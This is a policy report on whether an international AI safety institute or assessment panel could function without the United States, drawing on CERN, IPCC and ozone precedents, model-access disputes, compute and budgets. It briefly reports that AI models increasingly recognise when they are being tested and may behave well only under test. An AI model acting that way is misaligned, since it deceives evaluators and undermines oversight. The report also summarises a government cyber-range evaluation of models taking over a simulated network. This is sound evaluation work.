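The newest plan is closer to a real laboratory. France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. A consortium of governments would own a non-profit laboratory, which would hire researchers and choose projects. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, though part of this is computing time and engineering help. The governments are also considering providing 100 million hours of chip time a year, roughly what 11,000 chips running day and night would supply. The laboratory is not a safety institute, since its proposed research includes simulation and models of the physical world.

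LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is devoted to safety but is much smaller. In September 2026 it announced the money from Canada and Germany, which will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and its own computers in Canada (LawZero, 2026). This funding shows that two governments can finance a safety laboratory together fairly quickly. But they are funding an existing organisation and have not created an international one that other states can join and help to govern.

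### Objections and replies

The military value of AI is the most serious difficulty. CERN's members gave up little by banning military work, because particle collisions have almost no use in weapons. But to find out whether an AI model can attack a power grid, safety researchers have to learn how it would do so, and an attacker could use what they learn. An AI institute therefore could not safely adopt CERN's rule of publishing everything.

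The Centre for Future Generations would deal with this by separating open programmes from secure ones, where dedicated teams would do the sensitive research with very little outside collaboration. This seems workable among close allies, but it would work less well in a body that included both the United States and China, since each would want to know what the other's scientists were learning in the secure programmes. Frazier hopes that governments would share more once they were sure that no other member could turn the results to military or commercial use. They could perhaps be sure of that for a new safeguard, but hardly for a newly discovered weakness.

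Chatham House points out that researchers might need to copy a company's model to design good tests for it. A copy could leak, which would hurt the company and might spread a dangerous model before anyone had tested it properly. Researchers could avoid some of this risk by working on older or less capable models, which are often enough for interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. But to find out what the newest models can do, the institute would need controlled access to the companies' systems. Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises of access mean much without legal backing. Aircraft makers, by comparison, have to share safety information.

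An institute that needs the companies' help might also become too friendly with them. A council like CERN's, where only member states vote, would offer some protection. The Centre for Future Generations also proposes limiting companies to an advisory role. Companies without a vote can still gain influence through money, so the European Future AI Initiative is worth watching, because companies have pledged most of the resources announced so far.

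Some people worry that safety research speeds up the development of more powerful AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a company that trusts its safeguards may release a stronger model sooner. Safety and capability also overlap in LawZero's plans, since it expects its system to supply guardrails for other companies' models and to accelerate scientific discovery.

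In BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, Bengio answers that safety is "itself a core capability" and that science and public safety have to advance together. He accepts that safety and capability research overlap, and he defends the overlap. An institute could reduce the problem by choosing work with less commercial value, such as tests for dangerous behaviour. Ho and colleagues also assigned safety research and the building of frontier models to separate institutions. The objection applies much more strongly to the Centre for Future Generations' plan, since its institute would one day try to build some of the world's most advanced systems.

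The cost of computing depends heavily on the same choice. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's best chip units. CERN's next collider would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026), and would take until the mid-2040s to build. The Centre's proposed institute would need roughly twice that amount of money in three years. It would then have to keep buying chips, because AI chips last about four years on average.

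The think tank replied that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had done well with far less money than its American rivals. Chatham House adds that an institute can buy chips in stages, which isn't possible with a collider. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests that middle powers (influential countries such as Britain, India and Japan that can't match the United States or China) could share the costs and look for cheaper technical approaches. But Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, observes that middle powers have failed for years to get near the frontier and that even companies close to it are struggling.

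Staff would be expensive too. Juijn and colleagues reported that leading companies offered the best researchers millions of dollars in shares. A public institute could not match that pay for many researchers, but it could offer them freedom to publish and a purpose other than profit.

An institute that only studied safety could operate on much less than €30 billion. It could experiment on small or openly available models and ask for access to the largest ones when it needed to test them. This is the cheapest version, but it would depend almost entirely on the companies, most of them American, that own the largest models.

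## What would such a body lose without the United States?

The loss would vary by task. An assessment panel could summarise published research nearly as well without the US government, but a single order from Washington could stop an institute from testing unreleased American models. An institute doing its own research could do much of its work with models that anyone can download, though it would be some months behind the leading companies.

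| Task | Unreleased models | Computing power | Staff and money | Effect on developers | Possible without Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research | Not needed | Very little | Modest; American scientists can join as individuals | Indirect | Yes |
| Doing research | Needed for some questions | Moderate, unless it builds frontier models | Specialists and a large budget | Depends on whether companies adopt the results | Mostly, using open models |
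| Testing models | Essential for tests before release | Little for each test | Specialists and a large budget | Direct, if companies fix what testers find | Before release, only if companies agree and the US government doesn't stop them |
| Advising governments | Not needed | None | Modest | Through other countries' laws | Yes, though Washington may ignore the advice |

### How much of AI is American?

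Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. American institutions worked on 50 of them, Chinese institutions on 30, South Korean institutions on five, and European institutions on two. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. It is only a rough guide to the frontier because Epoch also includes models for their historical importance or high citation rates. Companies made 87 of the 95 models without academic partners, and universities made one without a company. A body that worked only with universities would therefore see little of the frontier.

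The American lead in computing is larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Germany, Japan and France were traditionally strong in scientific supercomputing, but their role in large AI clusters was marginal by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

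The American lead in model quality is much narrower. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026. The gap depends on the benchmark, and both countries have released stronger models since. Still, a body without American models would not have to rely on obsolete technology.

### Access to unreleased models

Governments most want to hear about a dangerous ability before a model is released, while the company can still add safeguards or delay the release. Britain's experience suggests that an outside body can test models that early even if the United States does not join it. Britain has no major AI developer, yet its AI Security Institute tests American models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.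 *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

Besides getting early access, the institute has tested models without their usual safeguards. An ordinary customer can't switch these off, so a tester may need the developer's help even after a model is on the market. In a test the institute published in December 2026, two OpenAI models running without these safeguards, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had to take control of part of a simulated company network. Both succeeded in every run they completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than the testers intended, so the test doesn't prove that they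 could break into a well-defended company.

This is good evidence that the body could get access to companies' models without American membership, but weaker evidence that the access would last, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. A tester that has agreements with several companies can keep working if one refuses access, although it can no longer compare all the leading models.

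That September, the White House's request for a prior American review posed a wider threat because it covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior American official described such reviews as the policy for every new frontier model.

Access returned after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and by mid-October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models. A delay of two or three weeks does little harm if the company also postpones the release, but otherwise the testers may find a problem only after customers have started using the model.

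Washington can also use export controls, which are legally binding. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the order also covered the company's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

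Under American law, most of an international institute's staff would be foreign nationals. A similar order could end their access immediately, even if the company wanted to help and the laboratory was on an American campus, as the Stanford plan of 2022 proposed. The US government therefore wouldn't have to join or fund such an institute, but it would have to not block it.

Britain is also an unusually favourable case, because it is a close American ally and its institute has had three years to build relationships with the companies. A body with Chinese or Russian members could hardly expect the same treatment.

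Some secrecy would remain even if Washington raised no objection. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister about the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, according to a summary by the business publication Inc. Russia. Tests that begin shortly before a launch would miss this period. OpenAI and Anthropic had shared data with the institute for its analysis, but many of the figures were the companies' own estimates.

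Access to models doesn't guarantee reliable test results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model may therefore behave well in tests but not in ordinary use.

A body that lost all special access could still study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Scientists developing better tests or safeguards could probably tolerate such a delay. It would be much worse for a body meant to give early warnings. By the time it found a dangerous ability in an open model, customers might have been using a closed model with the same ability for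 half a year. The delay would be longer if the closed model's maker had used it internally before releasing it.

### Computing power

Testing needs so little computing that a modest institute could afford a lot of it. In the British test, a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. With GPT-6 Astra it took about 43 hours and cost $429. At the higher price, $1 million would pay for about 2,300 runs. These prices cover the use of the model but not the salaries of the people who designed the test and built the network, and the British institute noted that larger budgets might produce stronger results.

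The cost of research is harder to estimate because it depends on the experiment. Studying a small open model may take only a few chips, but training a frontier model takes some of the largest computers in the world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if past trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Nine gigawatts is nearly a third of the power capacity that Stanford HAI estimated for all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

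An institute outside the United States could buy or rent enough computing for smaller experiments, but most of it would depend on American companies. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all the leading chips, but the designs are mostly American. The US government limits chip exports to China, so it might object if an institute with Chinese members used these chips. There is no good substitute yet. Epoch AI expected Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

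For an institute that only studies safety, computing is therefore a much smaller obstacle than access to models.

### Staff

Most AI researchers live outside the United States. Stanford HAI counted about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, compared with about 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany and 34,400 in Britain. The American figure is about 42% of the total for the 21 countries in the data, which exclude China. But these counts cover the whole field, and far fewer people have worked on the safety of frontier models, many of them at American companies.

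Recruiting may also be getting easier. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Some of those staying away might consider an international institute. Pay would still be a problem, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with attracting top technical staff while paying less than private companies.

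American scientists can also take part without their government. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 names many of the countries that nominated experts to its advisory panel, and the United States is not among them. But its writers include researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. An assessment panel can therefore draw on much of America's expertise without an American seat. This would be harder for a laboratory, because its staff would have to leave their jobs for years, while reviewing a draft takes a few days.

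### Money

Suppose that an institute costs $100 million a year and that its members expect the United States to pay 22%. Both numbers are only illustrative, since a new institute would negotiate its own budget and scale of contributions. The other members would owe $78 million between them. If the United States stayed out and the budget remained the same, they would have to find the whole $100 million:

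100 ÷ 78 ≈ 1.28

Each remaining country would pay about 28% more, so one that had expected to pay $5 million would pay about $6.4 million. The increase is larger than 22% because the missing 22% is divided among countries that were covering only 78% of the cost. In general, if the absent state's share is *s*, the others' bills rise by *s* ÷ (1 − *s*).

The increase grows quickly with the size of the missing share. If a second state due to pay 20% also withdrew, the remaining members would pay 72% more than they had planned. The American share could be well above 22% in a small group of rich countries that paid according to national income, as CERN's members do. If it were 40%, the absence of the United States would raise the other members' bills by two-thirds.

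The remaining members could afford to pay 28% more, though they wouldn't welcome it. The British institute's annual budget is about £66 million, or nearly $90 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. One medium-sized country already pays almost as much as the whole hypothetical institute would cost. Alternatively, the members could keep their original contributions and run a programme 22% smaller. Losing a large contributor after the work has started would be more disruptive, as the IPCC has found with American funding.

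American dues would make almost no difference to an institute that wanted frontier computing. The projected 2030 supercomputer would cost $100,000 per chip, so the missing $22 million would buy 220 of its two million chips, and the institute's entire $100 million budget would buy 1,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, or about $100 million an hour. A gift of computing time from an American company could easily be worth more to the institute than the US government's contribution.

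### Whether developers act on the findings

The US government could do more than any other government to get the leading companies to act on the body's findings. It could, for example, require all American developers to delay a release until they had fixed a weakness. A company that delayed voluntarily might lose customers to rivals that did not. Without American support, companies would probably accept cheap recommendations more readily than expensive ones.

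Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025. But the developers decide how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their plans, as the British institute complained in its letter. The institute intends to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models and being open about automated research. The companies' response will show how much a foreign public body can influence companies it can't compel.

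The body could also influence American companies through laws outside Washington's control. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, call for frontier developers to assess severe risks but leave most of the method undefined, as Jackson and colleagues point out. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without specifying them. An international body could help work them out, and American companies that wanted to satisfy European or Californian regulators would have a reason to use the results. But experts don't currently agree on the best methods, so the body would first have to do the research.

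Findings can also help people protect themselves. After the test on the simulated network, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A bank can follow such advice and strengthen its defences whether or not OpenAI changes its model. Such advice is much less useful against a loss of control inside an AI company, because the developer would have to act first.

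## What do earlier scientific bodies show about American participation?

American governments have usually backed international science when they could shape it, or when it offered something they couldn't get at home. In the 1980s the Reagan administration helped create the IPCC, partly to delay a climate treaty. The United States never joined CERN but has worked with it for decades. In January 2026 President Trump withdrew the country from the IPCC, and the panel's experience since then gives some idea of how an AI panel might work without American support.

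### How Washington shaped the climate panel

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that the world would warm more in the first half of the twenty-first century than at any time in human history. They attended as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, wanted to go straight from their findings to a climate treaty. He had just led negotiations for a convention on the ozone layer, and he wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz to urge action.

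*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes how the US government could not agree on a reply. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency had warned that climate change might be catastrophic, while the National Research Council had advised the country to wait and see. The Department of Energy objected to basing a treaty on the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects that resentment also played a part, since the department had its own climate assessment and was competing with the international one for the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were more open to a treaty, but they too wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first.

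The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate science. The Department of Energy got its official experts, and the White House got more time. The other two agencies got a process that would involve foreign governments and might make a treaty easier to negotiate later. American officials also wanted to limit Tolba's influence, because he had alienated some of their Latin American allies during the ozone talks, so they proposed that the World Meteorological Organization sponsor the panel jointly with his agency.

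A panel of scientists, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, already existed. Three international organisations had each appointed two experts to it in 1986, but it had no budget and no duty to report to governments. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who belonged to the group and became the IPCC's first chair, had his own reason for wanting governments involved. According to *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's early history, he argued that many developing countries didn't trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part.

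The United States was well placed to get the design it wanted. It gave more money to the UN system than any other country and had the most experience of assessing climate science. American officials worked out much of the plan for the IPCC in 1987, and the panel held its first session in November 1988. A State Department official chaired its working group on responses to climate change, which put him in a good position to influence any discussion of what governments should do. The Americans reportedly used this position to argue that their domestic policies were working and that nothing further was urgent. *Origin and Design* considers this kind of control a likely motive for the American proposal.

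Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, so if the White House hoped to prevent a treaty, it failed. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. The American plan may not have delayed the treaty by much either, because no coalition of influential governments was pushing for one in 1985.

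A government that dislikes regulation might likewise support an AI panel as an alternative to it, especially if it could choose the panel's design and some of its leaders. But the Reagan administration could redirect Tolba's campaign because it acted before a panel with real authority existed. The UN Panel on AI already exists, so Washington would have to accept other countries' design or persuade them to change it. American officials also know that the White House saw the IPCC partly as a way to buy time, and that it ended up helping governments negotiate a treaty. An administration that opposes binding rules on AI could reasonably expect an AI panel to do the same.

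### Why ozone was easier

In September 1987, the Reagan administration signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and which manufacturers then used in refrigerators and spray cans. A few months earlier, the administration had steered the World Meteorological Organization towards an intergovernmental climate panel. It dealt with the same UN official on both subjects, so a general dislike of UN science can't explain why it was much more cautious about climate change.

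American scientists did much of the research on ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, warned about CFCs in 1974, and NASA later helped organise the main international assessments. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted further limits for years, but in 1986 it supported an international agreement. The company could hope to sell substitutes, and a worldwide limit would stop foreign competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

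The early ozone assessments were small and informal, and scientists ran them with little involvement from most governments. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba during the ozone negotiations, told Agrawala that nobody could have repeated this for the climate because "politics caught up with ozone, climate change was born in politics". Limiting CFCs affected a few industries, whereas limiting carbon dioxide would affect the energy supply of every country. Also, influential governments already wanted an ozone treaty before the negotiations began.

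The Montreal Protocol made assessment a regular part of the treaty. Expert panels report at least every four years, and governments use the findings when they decide whether to tighten the limits. Unlike at the IPCC, governments don't approve the scientists' summaries line by line. Governments can therefore accept and act on a report whose wording they did not negotiate, at least when the remedy is affordable.

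Some of this could apply to AI, since a few companies in a few countries build frontier models, much as a few companies made CFCs. A developer that already pays for careful testing might welcome an international standard that required its rivals to pay for it too. Three American AI companies signed the Paris Call, so at least some of the industry will support voluntary international work on safety.

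But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the company could replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models for most of their income and have no safer product to sell. Scientists could also measure the ozone layer from the ground, from aircraft and from satellites without DuPont's permission, while an AI panel would have to ask the companies for access to their unreleased models.

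### CERN and the Super Collider

The United States never joined CERN, although an American physicist, Isidor Rabi, helped start it. At a UNESCO conference in 1950, he proposed that European countries build shared laboratories. The United States had powerful accelerators of its own and didn't need a European one.

In the 1980s the United States set out to build the world's most powerful accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in a ring about 87 kilometres around under Texas. American planners hoped that other countries would share the cost, but few offered much. The estimated cost more than doubled, to over $11 billion. The House of Representatives voted against the project in 1992, a vote Frazier cites, but the project survived until Congress cancelled it in October 1993. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug about 23 kilometres of tunnel.

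CERN approved its Large Hadron Collider the following year. In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to the collider and its detectors, much of it as equipment from American laboratories and companies. It became an observer at CERN rather than a member, so it could attend council meetings but not vote. American physicists still worked on both experiments that found the Higgs boson in 2012, and the United States used the results.

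An AI institute could offer the same terms. The US government could contribute to a single project, such as a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, without joining the organisation or committing to decades of funding. This would suit an administration that distrusts international bodies but wants some of what they produce.

American researchers would have less incentive to join an international AI institute than they had to join CERN. American physicists went to CERN because it had a machine they lacked at home. In AI, most of the best models and the largest computers are American, so an international institute could not attract American researchers with its equipment. It would have to offer something they can't easily get from a single company or country, such as a fair comparison of competing companies' models or reports of accidents from around the world.

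The Super Collider is relevant to plans like Stanford's, which would make an American agency the main sponsor of an international institute, because such an institute could lose most of its money in a single budget vote. CERN is less exposed to this risk because its members share the costs. An institute that studied only safety would be far cheaper than the Super Collider and might attract less opposition in Congress, but a small programme can also be easy to cut. The Super Collider is a poor guide to whether the United States can develop AI alone, because private companies pay for most American AI and Congress can't cancel their budgets.

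### The American departure from the IPCC

The United States began to withdraw from the IPCC almost a year before it announced that it was leaving. In February 2025 the Trump administration barred American officials from a session in Hangzhou, China. It was the first session the United States had ever missed, according to *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025). NASA also ended the contract for a ten-person team that supported the working group on cutting emissions.

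On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The list included the IPCC, the UN climate convention and IPBES, the biodiversity panel. The IPCC replied the next day that any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part in its work, "with or without a formal announcement". A future president could therefore bring the United States back into the IPCC's work just by sending a delegation.

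The meetings went on much as before. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told Keating and colleagues that about 60 member countries miss any given session and that nobody in Hangzhou mentioned the American absence. Since decisions need the consensus of the governments present, the panel didn't have to change its rules when one government left.

The loss of the support team was a more practical problem. Each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the developed country normally pays for staff to help the authors. Skea knew of no comparable case in the IPCC's history. But the group already had some staff in Malaysia, its other co-chair's home country, at an office the United States, Norway and New Zealand had helped set up. Its American co-chair, Katherine Calvin, kept her position even after the administration dismissed her as NASA's chief scientist.

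### What happened to the money

The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC since 1988. Keating and colleagues put the American total at more than 53 million Swiss francs, over four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor. American contributions averaged $1.7 million a year under President Biden and fell to zero under President Trump, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

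The money goes into a trust fund that pays for meetings, translation and the travel of experts from developing countries. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* reported that by April 2026 the fund had fallen in value by roughly 30%, and that the American withdrawal had left a gap of about $2 million a year. The IPCC was covering the gap from reserves. The fall in the fund happens to match the American share of past contributions, but uneven support from other countries also contributed to it.

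The IPCC's finances were getting worse before the Americans stopped paying. It has run growing deficits since 2024, when Biden was still president, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. In October 2026 Skea said that contributions stood at 3.5 million francs a year and would have to rise above 5.8 million unless the panel made deep cuts, a shortfall of at least 2.3 million. If the United States resumed its earlier contribution of $1.7 million, about 1.5 million francs at late-2026 exchange rates, that would close roughly two-thirds of the shortfall.

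Other countries could easily afford to replace American funding for the IPCC. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who has studied the IPCC for years, told Inside Climate News that five or six countries could do it by giving less than half a million dollars each. Other countries covered the shortfall when the first Trump administration cut its contributions in 2017. This time Sweden has promised to raise its contribution by 150%, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026).

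The response has otherwise been slow. More than 80% of the panel's 195 members have never paid anything, according to the Lowy Institute. Some months after the Bangkok session, an IPCC official said only 19% of the approved 2026 budget had arrived, according to the Pacific news service PINA. Governments benefit from the reports whether or not they pay, so each can wait for someone else to make up the shortfall.

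The IPCC's staff prepared nine financial scenarios for the years to 2029. Under the most severe spending cuts, the panel would hold all its meetings online and suspend several activities. This would save money but make it harder for delegates with poor internet connections or inconvenient time zones to take part, and many of them come from the countries whose participation the fund exists to support. Skea told Carbon Brief that the panel would run into real difficulty during the current assessment only if contributions stayed low and spending stayed high.

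### How American scientists stayed involved

In the past, Americans made up about 18% of the IPCC's authors. In 2025 the State Department cancelled the official American nomination process. Ten universities that were IPCC observers, and so could already nominate authors, then ran their own process with the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society. The group, called the US Academic Alliance, set up a website for nominations within weeks.

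The panel chose 664 authors for its three main reports, and 46 of them, or about 7%, are American. That is still more than any other country has, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*, whose count includes scientists with dual citizenship and American university posts. Charitable donors paid for American authors of the separate report on cities to attend meetings in person.

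The assessment that ended in 2014 had 210 American authors, so the number has fallen by more than three-quarters. The withdrawal doesn't explain all of this fall. Pamela McElwee, a Rutgers University professor who helped run the nominations, said the total number of American scientists was as high as in the previous assessment. If she meant authors and not just nominees, most of the fall came before Trump's second term. The IPCC has also been recruiting more widely, and for the first time more than half of its authors come from developing and emerging economies. McElwee told Inside Climate News that she didn't mind the smaller American share because it made room for others. She was more worried that the government might try to tell the remaining American authors what they could do.

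### The quarrel that began before the Americans left

The dispute over when to publish the IPCC's next reports has disrupted its work more than the American departure has, and it began earlier. Members have discussed since 2017 how to time the reports to fit the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress, and a task group ended its work in 2020 without a solution that everyone would accept.

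The United States was still a member when governments failed to agree on the current timetable, first in Istanbul in January 2024 and again in Sofia later that year. According to the Hindustan Times, it led the developed countries that wanted a faster schedule at the Istanbul session. Its departure deprived those countries of a powerful supporter, but its support had not been enough to win agreement at either session. Under the consensus rule, Saudi Arabia or India could have kept objecting however many countries disagreed with them.

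The United States also might not have helped if it had stayed. The Trump administration is hostile to climate policy and might have sided with the countries that wanted to publish later, or might have objected to the reports' contents. When every decision needs consensus, a member that opposes a panel's work can do more damage than an absent one. An AI panel that gave each government a veto over its findings would face the same danger if the United States joined reluctantly.

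The dispute and the shortage of money made each other worse. At the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing the budget before governments had settled the work plan, according to Hindustan Times. The panel was already spending more than it received, and long arguments made its meetings more expensive, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) had warned in March.

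The delegates in Addis Ababa did narrow the disagreement to four possible timetables, which *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) sets out. Two would complete the three main reports by the autumn of 2028, and the others would leave one or two of them until 2029. Governments had argued over the timetable for almost three years, and the proposed dates for the last report differed by at most ten months, from September 2028 to July 2029.

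When the session resumed online in December, the countries that opposed publication in 2028 first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way after China joined the majority, according to a French diplomatic source in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. Governments then approved about 10 million francs for 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) had observed after the March session that China and European countries could play a bigger part without the United States, which fits China's role in December.

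The agreed budget allows the panel to spend 10 million francs but doesn't supply the money, and much of it would have to come from reserves if contributions stayed at 3.5 million. Governments also postponed funding for some of the meetings that authors need to finish the main reports, according to UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań*, which cited Climate Home News. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that Robert Vautard, a French scientist who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading". He said that the work could continue, but under very difficult conditions.

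The countries that want a slower schedule may now get it by default. Skea had warned that the panel could publish all three reports by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on the dates before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Governments will not discuss the timetable again until March 2027.

### Why an AI panel might find it harder

Less than a year after the United States formally withdrew, the IPCC still has its authors, its procedures and a budget, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run an AI assessment panel without the United States. The sums involved are small. American academics have already written for the International AI Safety Report without needing a nomination from their government.

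The IPCC had advantages that a new AI panel would lack. When the Americans left, it had been working for 37 years, it had financial reserves, and governments were used to relying on its reports. A panel in its first or second year could not survive for long on its reserves, and some governments might take an American refusal as a reason not to join.

The biggest difference between the IPCC and an AI panel is in their access to evidence. Most of the research the IPCC needs is published, and American officials can't stop foreign researchers from reading it. Much of the evidence on AI is private, and the US government can cut outsiders off from a model at short notice, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A hostile US government could therefore take away some of the evidence an AI panel studies as well as its funding.

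Even for the climate panel, the full damage may take years to appear. American satellites and measurements were essential to its first reports, and the Trump administration has closed important research programmes and cut funding, according to Bloomberg Government. The current assessment can still draw on research from before the cuts, but later ones will have less data unless other countries replace what the United States used to collect.

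The universities' rescue of the nomination process would also be harder to repeat in full for AI. Most climate scientists can work on IPCC reports without harming their employer's business. Many experts on frontier models work for the companies that make them, and a company may not want its staff to help write a report that could drive away customers. Oil companies have also long had a great deal to lose from the IPCC's findings, but scientists could measure temperatures without their permission.

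## Why does the US government object, and how good are its reasons?

In February 2026 the US government gave five reasons for opposing the UN Panel: national sovereignty, the limits of the UN's mandate, the influence of authoritarian states, harm to innovation and the way the UN chose the members. Most of these would be reasonable objections to an international regulator, but the Panel is a scientific body. The objections about authoritarian influence and the choice of members still apply, though better rules could deal with much of both. A stronger argument, which American officials rarely make openly, is that scientific reports can lead other governments to regulate American companies.

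### How the position changed

The United States used to support international texts on AI under presidents of both parties. During Trump's first term, it endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, although it had disliked the original plan for the partnership. Under Biden, it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. In 2024 it led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

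The second Trump administration changed course at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where it refused to sign a non-binding declaration. Vice President JD Vance spoke there of "hand-wringing about safety", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration objected that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and warned of the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over them.

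Yet the United States did not force a vote on the UN Panel, which the General Assembly created by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN's official summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records American remarks only on another resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics. The American delegate demanded a vote on that resolution, arguing that it duplicated other work and distracted the UN from peace and security, and cast the only vote against it. So the administration was willing to oppose a resolution alone that morning, but it let the Panel's resolution pass. It may still have had private reservations about the Panel.

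The US government openly stated its opposition a month later, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS noted that American officials then stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

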